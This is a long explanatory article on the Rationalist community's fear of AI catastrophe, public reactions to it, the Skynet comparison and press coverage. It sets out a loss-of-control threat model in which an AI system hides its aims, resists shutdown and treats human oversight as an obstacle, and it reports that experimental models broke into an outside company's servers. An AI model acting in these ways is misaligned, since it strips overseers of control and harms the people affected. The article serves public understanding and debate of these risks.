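# How the public sees Rationalist fears of AI catastrophe, and who shares them

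## Who the Rationalists are and what they fear from AI

The Rationalists are an online and San Francisco Bay Area community that formed in the late 2000s around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his discussion site, LessWrong. Members try to reason better, paying particular attention to probability and known biases in human judgement. Many also think that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. The capital letter distinguishes them from the largely unrelated philosophical rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz.

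Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about AI. In the mid-1990s, as a teenager, he discovered the Extropians, a group who expected technology to bring about something close to utopia, according to a New York Times essay by a Georgetown University computer scientist, republished in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026). In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, initially to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky changed his mind during the institute's first three years, when he concluded that matching such a machine's values to human ones would be a problem in its own right. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

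From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning, morality and AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong, as the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, recounts in its entry on the site. Readers know the posts as the Sequences. Scott Alexander, a Bay Area psychiatrist who writes under that pen name, soon became a regular contributor. He started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Much of what he writes has nothing to do with AI, and his audience is probably the larger one: *ACX Survey Results 2025* thanks 5,975 people for answering his reader survey, while LessWrong's census for 2024 drew 279. (Alexander emails his survey to every subscriber, so the true gap is likely smaller.)

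Journalists often treat Rationalists, effective altruists, longtermists and the staff of AI companies as one group. The groups overlap but are distinct. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and much of its effort goes to global health and farm animals. Longtermism is the moral view that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. Someone can reject it and still fear AI, because the catastrophe Yudkowsky describes would kill people who are alive now. In LessWrong's 2023 census of its users, 28% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no.

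Funding ties the groups together more closely than shared membership does. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *machine intelligence research institute* entry. By June 2022, LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs it, had received $2 million from the Future Fund, $760,000 from Open Philanthropy and over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum.

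The AI companies are harder to place, because some of the people who run them learned to worry about AI from the same writings as the Rationalists. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major backer. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI took alignment too lightly. The essay in Ara describes these connections but concedes that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would probably not call themselves rationalists today. Yudkowsky and MIRI want all AI development, including at these companies, to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

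Michael Borella's article *The Weird Philosophies Adjacent to the AI Movement*, published on the law blog Patent Docs in May 2025, illustrates how the merging happens. Borella presents the longtermist case for giving future people the same weight as the living, says this thinking is sometimes called effective altruism, and then counts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among the rationalists. Andreessen thinks failing to adopt AI is more dangerous than AI itself, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's position. A newcomer could finish the article believing that the Rationalists want AI built faster.

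### The loss-of-control argument

Yudkowsky and MIRI fear a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and people can no longer stop them. The argument has four steps.

1. **AI systems grow more capable than people.** At some point they outdo humans at nearly all mental tasks, including planning, persuasion and the design of further AI. The Rationalists call such a system a superintelligence.
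2. **Their aims are not reliably the intended ones.** Developers do not write a modern system's aims into it line by line. They train it, by strengthening whatever produces good scores. Quite different aims can produce the same good scores during training and come apart later, in situations that the training never covered.
3. **Almost any aim gives a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.** A system whose aim is to prove theorems will prove more of them with more computers, and none at all if someone switches it off. The same holds for making money or curing disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence.
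4. **A capable enough system could succeed.** If it plans better than the people trying to contain it, it can hide its intentions until they are no longer able to interfere.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, describes an AI system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale. Humanity dies out because its survival does not matter to the system's aims. Unlike the Terminator films, this argument does not require malice or a robot army. The review also covers two other routes to an AI catastrophe, in which people use AI to wage more destructive wars or AI advances dangerous science faster than anyone can govern it. Loss of control, as in the first scenario, is the most discussed route and the one most directly linked to extinction.

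Sceptics tend to reject one particular step of the argument. Some doubt that machines will outthink people any time soon. Others accept that they will, but expect engineers to correct bad aims as they appear, as they do other faults. Still others object that the third step applies to a machine that pursues one goal relentlessly, and trained systems may not work like that. Yudkowsky replies to those who trust engineers to fix the problem that the steps together rule out trial and error, because if the first serious failure involves a system that can defeat its makers, nobody will get to learn from it. Much of the disagreement about how alarmed to be is over whether smaller failures will come first, and whether people will learn the right lesson from them.

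### How likely they think it is

Rationalists like to put numbers on beliefs. They use p(doom), a term that began partly as a joke, for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Opponents call people with high numbers doomers. Estimates vary widely. MIRI calls human extinction "the default outcome". In 2023, Alexander put his own figure at about a third, and Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25% in an interview.

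An older poll, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, asked people who worked on AI risk how likely it was that too little technical safety research would leave the future drastically worse than it could have been. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. A discussion of the same poll, *predict responses to the existential risk from ai survey*, gives a mean of 70% for MIRI staff and about 19% for everyone else. Only five respondents identified themselves as MIRI staff, so the 70% is a rough figure, but the gap is wide, and many of the community's best-known public voices come from MIRI.

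More recent estimates vary just as widely. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a gathering of leaders in the field estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. They had all come because they already took the danger seriously, so the median doesn't show what AI researchers in general think. It also combines extinction with loss of power, which some respondents viewed very differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and a few thought disempowerment might not be so bad. Bostrom's definition of existential risk has the same ambiguity, since it covers both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. On balance, the respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the loss-of-control problem, while 43 of the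 59 wanted more work on the danger of a small group of humans using obedient AI to seize power.

### How the worry went public

For its first decade the discussion stayed among enthusiasts. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to mailing lists for Extropians and other transhumanists on 1 January 2000, and SL4, a list devoted to superintelligence and existential risk, opened five weeks later. LessWrong brought in more people after 2009. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought in many more, because he was an Oxford philosopher making a similar case in academic prose, and because Elon Musk recommended the book.

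ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The statement gives no probability and doesn't ask for a pause, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. Their signatures also made it harder for reporters to describe the worry as belonging only to one Californian subculture.

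MIRI had by then lost hope that its research would succeed in time, and turned to persuading the public. Two works published in 2025 reached readers who had never heard of LessWrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, came out in April and follows a race between American and Chinese developers month by month. In one of its two endings, the machines kill everyone. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

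Events did more in 2026, when experimental OpenAI models broke into an outside company's servers on their own in July. The essay in Ara reports that the public mood about AI had suddenly soured by September, but it denies that the break-in shows machines rising against their masters. Someone who accepts the four steps would probably see the break-in as the kind of unintended behaviour that the second step predicts.

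### The claim, the people and the manner

The same essay passes judgement on three different things, and public reactions to the Rationalists make little sense until one separates them.

People can weigh the claim that AI may end humanity without having any opinion of Yudkowsky. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, who cite the survey, add that many research leaders think such outcomes are highly unlikely.

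The essay in Ara dwells on shared houses in the Bay Area where talk of AI safety went along with polyamory and psychedelics, and concludes that the heads of AI companies are "more eccentric than we think". None of this affects whether the four steps hold. But if several chief executives absorbed the worry from one set of blog posts, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached it separately.

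The third object is the speakers' manner. The essay criticizes Altman and Amodei for responding to incidents with their own products as if they were outside observers of an unstoppable force of nature. A reader could share that irritation while accepting the claim and having nothing against either man.

Agreeing with a worry is also different from ranking it high. Pollsters call the ranking salience. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from the discrimination, loss of privacy and weakening of labour rights that AI already threatens to cause. That is mainly a complaint about priorities, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could make it. When a separate survey asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. The surveys'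 samples and questions differ, so their figures are not directly comparable. But a researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster can consistently worry more about disinformation, and a poll that asks only about the disaster will make her look more alarmed than she is.

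## The Skynet comparison and what films do to belief

Journalists often compare the Rationalists' worry to Skynet, the military computer network in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. As Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) retells the plot, Skynet becomes sentient, perceives humanity as a threat and attacks, first with the world's nuclear weapons and then with an army. When the survivors fight back and win, Skynet sends a cyborg, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to undo their victory. Rationalists have mostly disliked the comparison, although their own scenario has a lot in common with the film's plot.

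| | Skynet | The Rationalist scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Turns on people once it becomes self-aware | Consciousness is irrelevant; only the system's behaviour matters |
| Motive | Sees people as a threat | People are in the way, or might switch the system off |
| Origin | The military builds it to run strategic defence | Usually a company trains a general-purpose system |
| Weapons | Nuclear missiles, then armed robots | Whatever works, perhaps something nobody has thought of |
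| Human resistance | Survivors organise and win | Little or none, because the system waits until nobody can stop it |
| Speed | Self-aware 25 days after going online, then decides "in a microsecond" | Disputed; Yudkowsky expects a fast rise, others a slower loss of control |

In both the Skynet story and the catastrophe Rationalists fear, people hand over more control than they can take back, and the system then acts against them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the government removes human decisions from strategic defence, and the operators try to shut Skynet down only after it has become self-aware.

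The films barely cover the second step of the loss-of-control argument, in which training produces aims that nobody intended. They show that a machine might defend itself, but not how it came to have aims. Their emphasis on self-awareness could also mislead viewers who doubt that computers can be conscious into thinking there is nothing to fear. In the Rationalist argument, a system without consciousness could be just as dangerous.

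Probably the largest difference is that Yudkowsky's superintelligence would leave humans no chance to resist. Skynet never does anything very clever, so John Connor, who leads the survivors, can beat it.

### The dispute over using the comparison

In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called the idea of "spontaneously malicious" AI a cartoon fear and a straw man. Yudkowsky said people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, the host Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat was real. Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged serious work by making it sound ridiculous.

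The pseudonymous writer skluug, who quotes both exchanges in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that Harris and Piper have misremembered the film. Skynet doesn't hate anyone. A character in the first film explains that it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back because its operators are trying to shut it down. Its behavior is an example of instrumental convergence, the third step of the loss-of-control argument. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, similarly turns on the crew because it believes that switching it off would endanger the mission. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

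The dialogue supports this, but audiences may not remember a few lines. Most of the first film is about a cyborg hunting a woman, and a viewer could easily conclude that machines are hostile to people.

Denying that an AI catastrophe would resemble the Terminator films can also lead to errors. Dylan Matthews's Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier" drew on two scenarios by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean influence over people through persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant resources of every kind, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

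skluug also makes an argument about honesty. People find the plot of *The Terminator* silly, advocates don't want to look silly, and so they say that their worry is something else. But much of what sounds silly about the plot is that an AI exterminates humanity, which is exactly what the advocates fear. Listeners who are told that the danger is nothing like the film, and then hear a description that sounds just like it, may wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

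This charge fits Piper's exchange rather well. Yglesias had asked whether AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's existence, not about time travel, and a listener could have taken her reply for a no. The charge is less fair to someone who objects to a metal skeleton at the top of an article, because that objection corrects a real mistake about robots. A speaker can accept the premise and then list the differences, and skluug's answer would have been roughly yes, apart from the time travel.

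Saying only that AI won't be like Skynet also lets listeners decide for themselves what the danger is instead. Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* rejects the Skynet scenario and advises readers to worry more about the motives of the people behind the algorithms. Yudkowsky rejects the same comparison, but he expects a machine to kill everyone.

skluug hopes that the film's fame could help the cause, and points to asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with growing political support for work on asteroid defence. It isn't a strong precedent. The public had recently seen news of a comet striking Jupiter, so the films had a real event behind them, and Ord himself was not optimistic that other risks could repeat the success.

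The claim that Skynet invites ridicule is about audiences, and researchers have some evidence on what audiences think.

### Who thinks of Skynet, and who believes it

Few people name Skynet when asked what AI is. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind. Robots came up 554 times. About 11% of respondents mentioned science fiction of some kind, but only 35 people, under 2% of the sample, named the Terminator or Skynet. Such answers were even rarer in *Scary Robots* (2019), for which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain. Of the 622 who explained how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots, 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*.

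The film matters much more when people imagine how AI might go wrong. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024–25, after it. When asked to describe a very negative future, many students thought first of *The Terminator*. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One man said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

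More people had heard the claim that AI could become more powerful than humans than thought it likely, in a survey by Cave and colleagues. The survey showed respondents eight short claims about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. One, labelled "Uprising", read "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44% had heard it before, 45% felt concerned and 7% excited, while 30% thought it likely and 16% unlikely. More people, 51%, were concerned about becoming over-reliant on machines that replace human workers and companions. The Uprising claim doesn't mention killing, and someone could agree with it while thinking of chess or stock trading, so the 30% doesn't measure belief in extinction.

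Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. Respondents could tick any of ten things they believed AI can do. About 19% (228 people) ticked "take over the world", and 624 ticked "replace human jobs". They also rated films and series for realism. About 35% thought the Terminator franchise portrayed AI realistically and 49% thought it didn't. For *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong in everyday life, the figures were 57% and 29%.

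Before the survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. Only one participant called a doomsday realistic, and that person expected it to be nothing like the films. The participant thought an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another would "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to optimise some product. This is close to the Rationalist scenario, and the participant reached it by rejecting the Hollywood one, much as Piper would want.

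The Budapest interviews partly support both sides of the dispute. Only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. Most thought that the films exaggerate real problems, which suggests that listeners would not simply laugh at a speaker who accepts the comparison. But the students tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. Their interviews were not designed to test that, though individual cases are easy to find. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus group study about AI in health care, one participant recalled that Schwarzenegger's films had made AI seem "a fantasy world".

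The belief that an AI catastrophe is far off may be a bigger obstacle for the Rationalists than ridicule. A student who expects a machine uprising in 2150 already accepts much of their premise but still has no reason to support a pause now.

### Does watching change minds?

Many academics think that films distort public opinion. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars from computing, literature, education and other fields. The scholars complained that the dominant stories about AI swing between threat and miracle cure and distract people from what the technology does. They know the subject well, but they were describing how stories affect other people, and studies of audiences have found much weaker effects.

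Nader and colleagues found that people who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Among people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically, 24% believed it, compared with 19% of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic. The researchers report this link as statistically significant, but a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be due to chance. The people who found the portrayals realistic were also considerably more optimistic about AI's future. Even if the link is real, the survey can't establish its direction, because someone who already expects a takeover will probably find *The Terminator* more realistic.

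A University of Delaware summary of the March 2020 survey reports that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of people who don't watch it. The gap may reflect differences in age, sex, income and interest in technology rather than an effect of science fiction. When Brewer and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, viewing had no significant relationship with their broader measure of support for AI.

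They surveyed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn to see how their opinions had changed. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change. Its effect seemed to depend on how closely people also followed technology news. On a scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI, the model predicted 2.89 for regular viewers who followed technology news closely and 2.30 for people who followed it as closely but didn't watch science fiction. Among people who ignored technology news, viewers and non-viewers hardly differed.

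Conversation had the opposite effect. Science fiction fans who often talked about technology had a predicted score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable at the time, made the menacing films look exaggerated, while frightening plots made better material for conversation than friendly ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't record what anyone talked about. Together, the combined effects accounted for less than one extra percentage point of the variation in opinion.

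Other studies disagree about the direction of the link. An early one, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, found more positive attitudes to robots among people who had seen more robot films. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, writing on Good Authority about their own experiment, reported the reverse for autonomous weapons. They asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that they were reminded of the films first, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition, but these viewers were a small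 part of the sample. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned fiction.

### An experiment with pictures of Skynet

The experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing Yudkowsky's complaint about Terminator pictures. It was part of the March 2020 survey and had the same 1,936 participants. Each person read a short definition of AI, then received one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures at random.

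The "social progress" text presented AI as a way to improve lives and solve the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" text warned that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both texts and a fourth read neither. Participants saw pictures of virtual assistants (an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo), two friendly-looking personal robots, or menacing film AIs (the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film), or saw no pictures. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

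The texts had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful text and 2.41 after the frightening one, and neither differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no extra text. The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but their effect depended on the text beside them. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful text appeared with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening text appeared with pictures of Skynet and Ultron.

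That difference of about half a point can't be attributed to the Skynet picture alone, because the two groups also read different texts. They are also the highest and lowest of sixteen groups, and the extremes of any sixteen averages will differ somewhat by chance. Bingaman and colleagues call the interaction small. They measured opinion immediately after a single, brief exposure.

Even so, the result fits poorly with the argument that pictures of the Terminator make warnings about extinction look ridiculous. If they did, the warning should have lost force when Skynet appeared beside it, but that combination produced the least support for AI. The pictures may still have made people both dislike AI and take the talk of extinction less seriously, since the researchers didn't ask participants how likely a catastrophe was or what they thought of the people who warn about it. Later experiments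 on extinction headlines address those questions more directly.

### After ChatGPT

Most of these figures date from when the AI people used was Siri or Alexa. Nobody seems to have repeated the picture experiment since, and most newer work studies other questions. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States in 2022–23. Ideas about weaponised AI from English-language popular culture were common in all four countries, with some local variation, and respondents leaned negative and mostly wanted regulation. *R2 or T2?*, a newsletter from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the answer, reports that 65% of American adults often or sometimes see AI depicted in films. Neither survey shows that films caused anyone's opinion. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*,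 a review of English-language research published up to 2025, concludes that science fiction's influence on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

The best evidence of change over time comes from the two rounds of interviews in Budapest, although these were small samples of different students. In 2021–22 many had never used anything they regarded as real AI, and films were often their main source of ideas about its future. By 2024–25 Vicsek and Pinter found that students drew more on their own use of ChatGPT and similar tools, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought ChatGPT's fluency meant the films might have been partly right, while others said that using it had shown them how much the films exaggerate.

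## How newspapers and magazines describe the worry

Unlike films, news reports present an AI catastrophe as something that might really happen, but they mention it less often than complaints about alarmist journalism suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the widest count. It covers English-language news articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI and sorted the harms by type. One article could report several harms.

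| Type of harm | Examples | Share of articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent or sexual content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
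| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in just under 3% of the researchers' 42,853 articles on AI. Even that may overstate how much alarm readers saw, because an article counts if it reports the danger at all. A column ridiculing Yudkowsky could count as well as an interview with him.

The figures are approximate. The researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting of 1,060 harms with their own and found about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They also failed to download most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably under-represented. The sample stops in 2024, before the busiest period.

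European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risk most, in about 9% of articles on harm, and African outlets least. The North American figure was 6.7%, which is perhaps surprising given that many Rationalists live there. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). The share among right-leaning outlets in Oceania was 23.1%, but the sample contains very few of them. Allaham and colleagues don't try to explain these differences.

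Their study doesn't record whom the reporters quoted, but an older British one does. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute reviewed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets in 2018, and found that nearly 60% of the articles followed from an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources worked in industry, almost twice the share from universities. If reporters still rely on industry this much, many readers will hear about the risk of extinction from people who sell AI.

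Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied what people argue about rather than how often. They combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates, over how developers make AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. In the last debate, a union official worried about jobs and a Rationalist worried about extinction may both want to slow down, so a reporter who sorts people by how fast they want AI to develop will group them together.

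Worry about losing control of AI also appeared in the press before ChatGPT. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis of 30 years of New York Times articles, in which Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found growing concern about loss of control and growing hope for AI's use in medicine.

### The expert warning

Counts show little about how an article presents the worry. Journalists choose a frame, the angle from which they present an issue, and the one most favorable to the Rationalists is the expert warning. On 30 May 2023, Kevin Roose reported on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in a New York Times article headlined "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". Readers encountered the claim as a warning from Altman, Hinton and Bengio, and could take it seriously without having heard of LessWrong.

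The case for reporting who holds the worry is that a reporter can't settle whether a future machine would escape control, but they can establish who thinks it would and what those people know about AI. If several of the people who invented a technology say it might kill everyone, that is news whether or not they are right. But skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world.

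### A fringe idea with rich backers

Other journalists have focused on the community itself. In February 2021, Cade Metz of the New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", in which he presented Alexander's blog as a way to understand how people who build AI think. He dwelled on the contentious opinions that the blog's readers were willing to discuss. Alexander had taken the blog down the previous June because the newspaper planned to print his real name, so he and the newspaper were already on bad terms when the article appeared.

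In March 2024 Zack M. Davis, a longtime LessWrong contributor, recorded a conversation with Metz and published part of it. Davis objected to a passage that said Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and then immediately described Murray's views about race and IQ. The Alexander post it referred to was about poverty. Metz stood by the passage. The dispute was about Alexander's politics, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. In August 2025 Metz wrote about the community again, in an article whose title called it a "techno-religion". Scholars have since examined that comparison more closely.

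The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, complains that most reporters quote the warnings and leave out the movement behind them. She has a point where money is involved, because readers who learn that three organisations are worried would probably want to know if the same donor funds all three.

Josh Marshall, the founder of the American political news site Talking Points Memo, tried to supply what Weiss-Blatt finds missing, though he admitted in the site's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* that he was struggling to make sense of the debate over AI safety. He gave his impressions of these circles in another article on the site, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, on 6 October 2026. He found it bizarre that an industry would call its product essential and inevitable while giving it a significant chance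 of exterminating everyone within a few years. He found rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists both among the people building AI and among those sounding the alarm, and called them all the "REL nexus". The label is convenient, but it groups people who want to build superintelligence carefully with those who want nobody to build it.

A friend told Marshall that the risks could be real even if the ideas were weird, and Marshall agreed. Two days later, in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he described a report from the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the American government, that the friend had recommended. He liked its advice to establish that new systems are safe before building them and to give public institutions a say. But he found that its footnotes led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the philosophers Toby Ord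 and William MacAskill, and the institutes around them. Marshall called this a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem" and wrote that he didn't know who the reliable narrators were.

This objection is stronger than the ones about fedoras or shared houses. RAND's agreement with the field's founders counts for much less if it only repeats their arguments. But a young field will cite its founders heavily whether they were right or wrong. Marshall distrusts these founders mainly for their values and for thinking he considers "sloppy and even juvenile", and someone could check the arguments RAND borrowed from them without trusting them.

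### Company hype

In the hype frame, AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. In autumn 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the story of extinction by AI, and that it is time to challenge it. The suspicion is reasonable on its face, because a company that says its software might outwit humanity is also saying that the software is very clever. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing that autumn to sell shares to the public.

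Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the accusation that AI safety is a corporate plot. In the first, talk of danger serves as advertising. In the second, talk of extinction takes up newspaper space that could have gone to stories about plagiarism or water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, where companies persuade the government that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI, and so get rid of smaller competitors.

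He considers all three clearly false. He argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. Over half of them put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10% or more. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also says all three would be incredibly dumb plots.

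The first two points are strong arguments against the idea that companies invented the worry, but weaker ones against the idea that companies use it. People were discussing the worry on mailing lists before OpenAI existed. But an executive can sincerely fear his product and still notice that the fear impresses investors, or prefer a regulation that also burdens his rivals. Alexander's last point is the weakest, since companies do adopt bad strategies.

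### Distraction from present harm

The journal *Nature* published the best-known version of the distraction argument in a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors objected that talk of doomsday helps technology companies and lets a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the debate, while people who study or suffer AI's existing harms go unheard. Legislators have limited time, and discussing superintelligence leaves them less of it for problems such as faulty welfare algorithms.

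The editors' worry about who gets heard is hard to test with article counts. Their worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is easier to test, and the news data don't support it very well. For every article that mentioned existential risk, Allaham and colleagues counted about seven on societal harms and between four and five on legal ones. They conclude that news media focused more on harms people could already see than on what public figures said about superintelligence. Present harms might have received even more coverage without the talk of extinction, but only an experiment could show that. And if the loss-of-control argument is right, it would be too late to act once the danger is present.

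### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in September 2025 that makes the extinction argument to general readers. It reached the New York Times bestseller list in its first week, a strong result for a book on AI alignment, though many of the first buyers presumably agreed with it already.

Reviewers often rated the writing and the argument differently. Jacob Aron in *New Scientist* found the book very readable but its argument fatally flawed. David Shariatmadari in the *Guardian* praised its clarity but found its conclusions hard to swallow, though that isn't a reason to reject them. Stephen Marche in the *New York Times* complained mainly about the presentation, saying the parables and the extra notes behind QR codes reminded him of a Scientology manual. Adam Becker in the *Atlantic* disliked both the writing and the argument. He found the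 authors condescending and thought they had failed to make a scientific case.

Readers argued along similar lines in the comments beneath a piece on the book in the online magazine The Argument. One reasoned that electricity is far faster than nerve signals and software is easy to copy, so one machine as clever as Einstein could soon become millions. Another replied wearily that this only repeated the book and "AI doomers endless blog posts", then raised an objection about the limits of intelligence.

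A title with "everyone dies" in it also invites rejection from people who think extinction is far from certain, with perhaps a 10% chance, but who might still favour most of the book's proposals.

### The Coxon resignation

A year later, seven posts on X reached far more people than the book had. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a large model acquires most of its abilities. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

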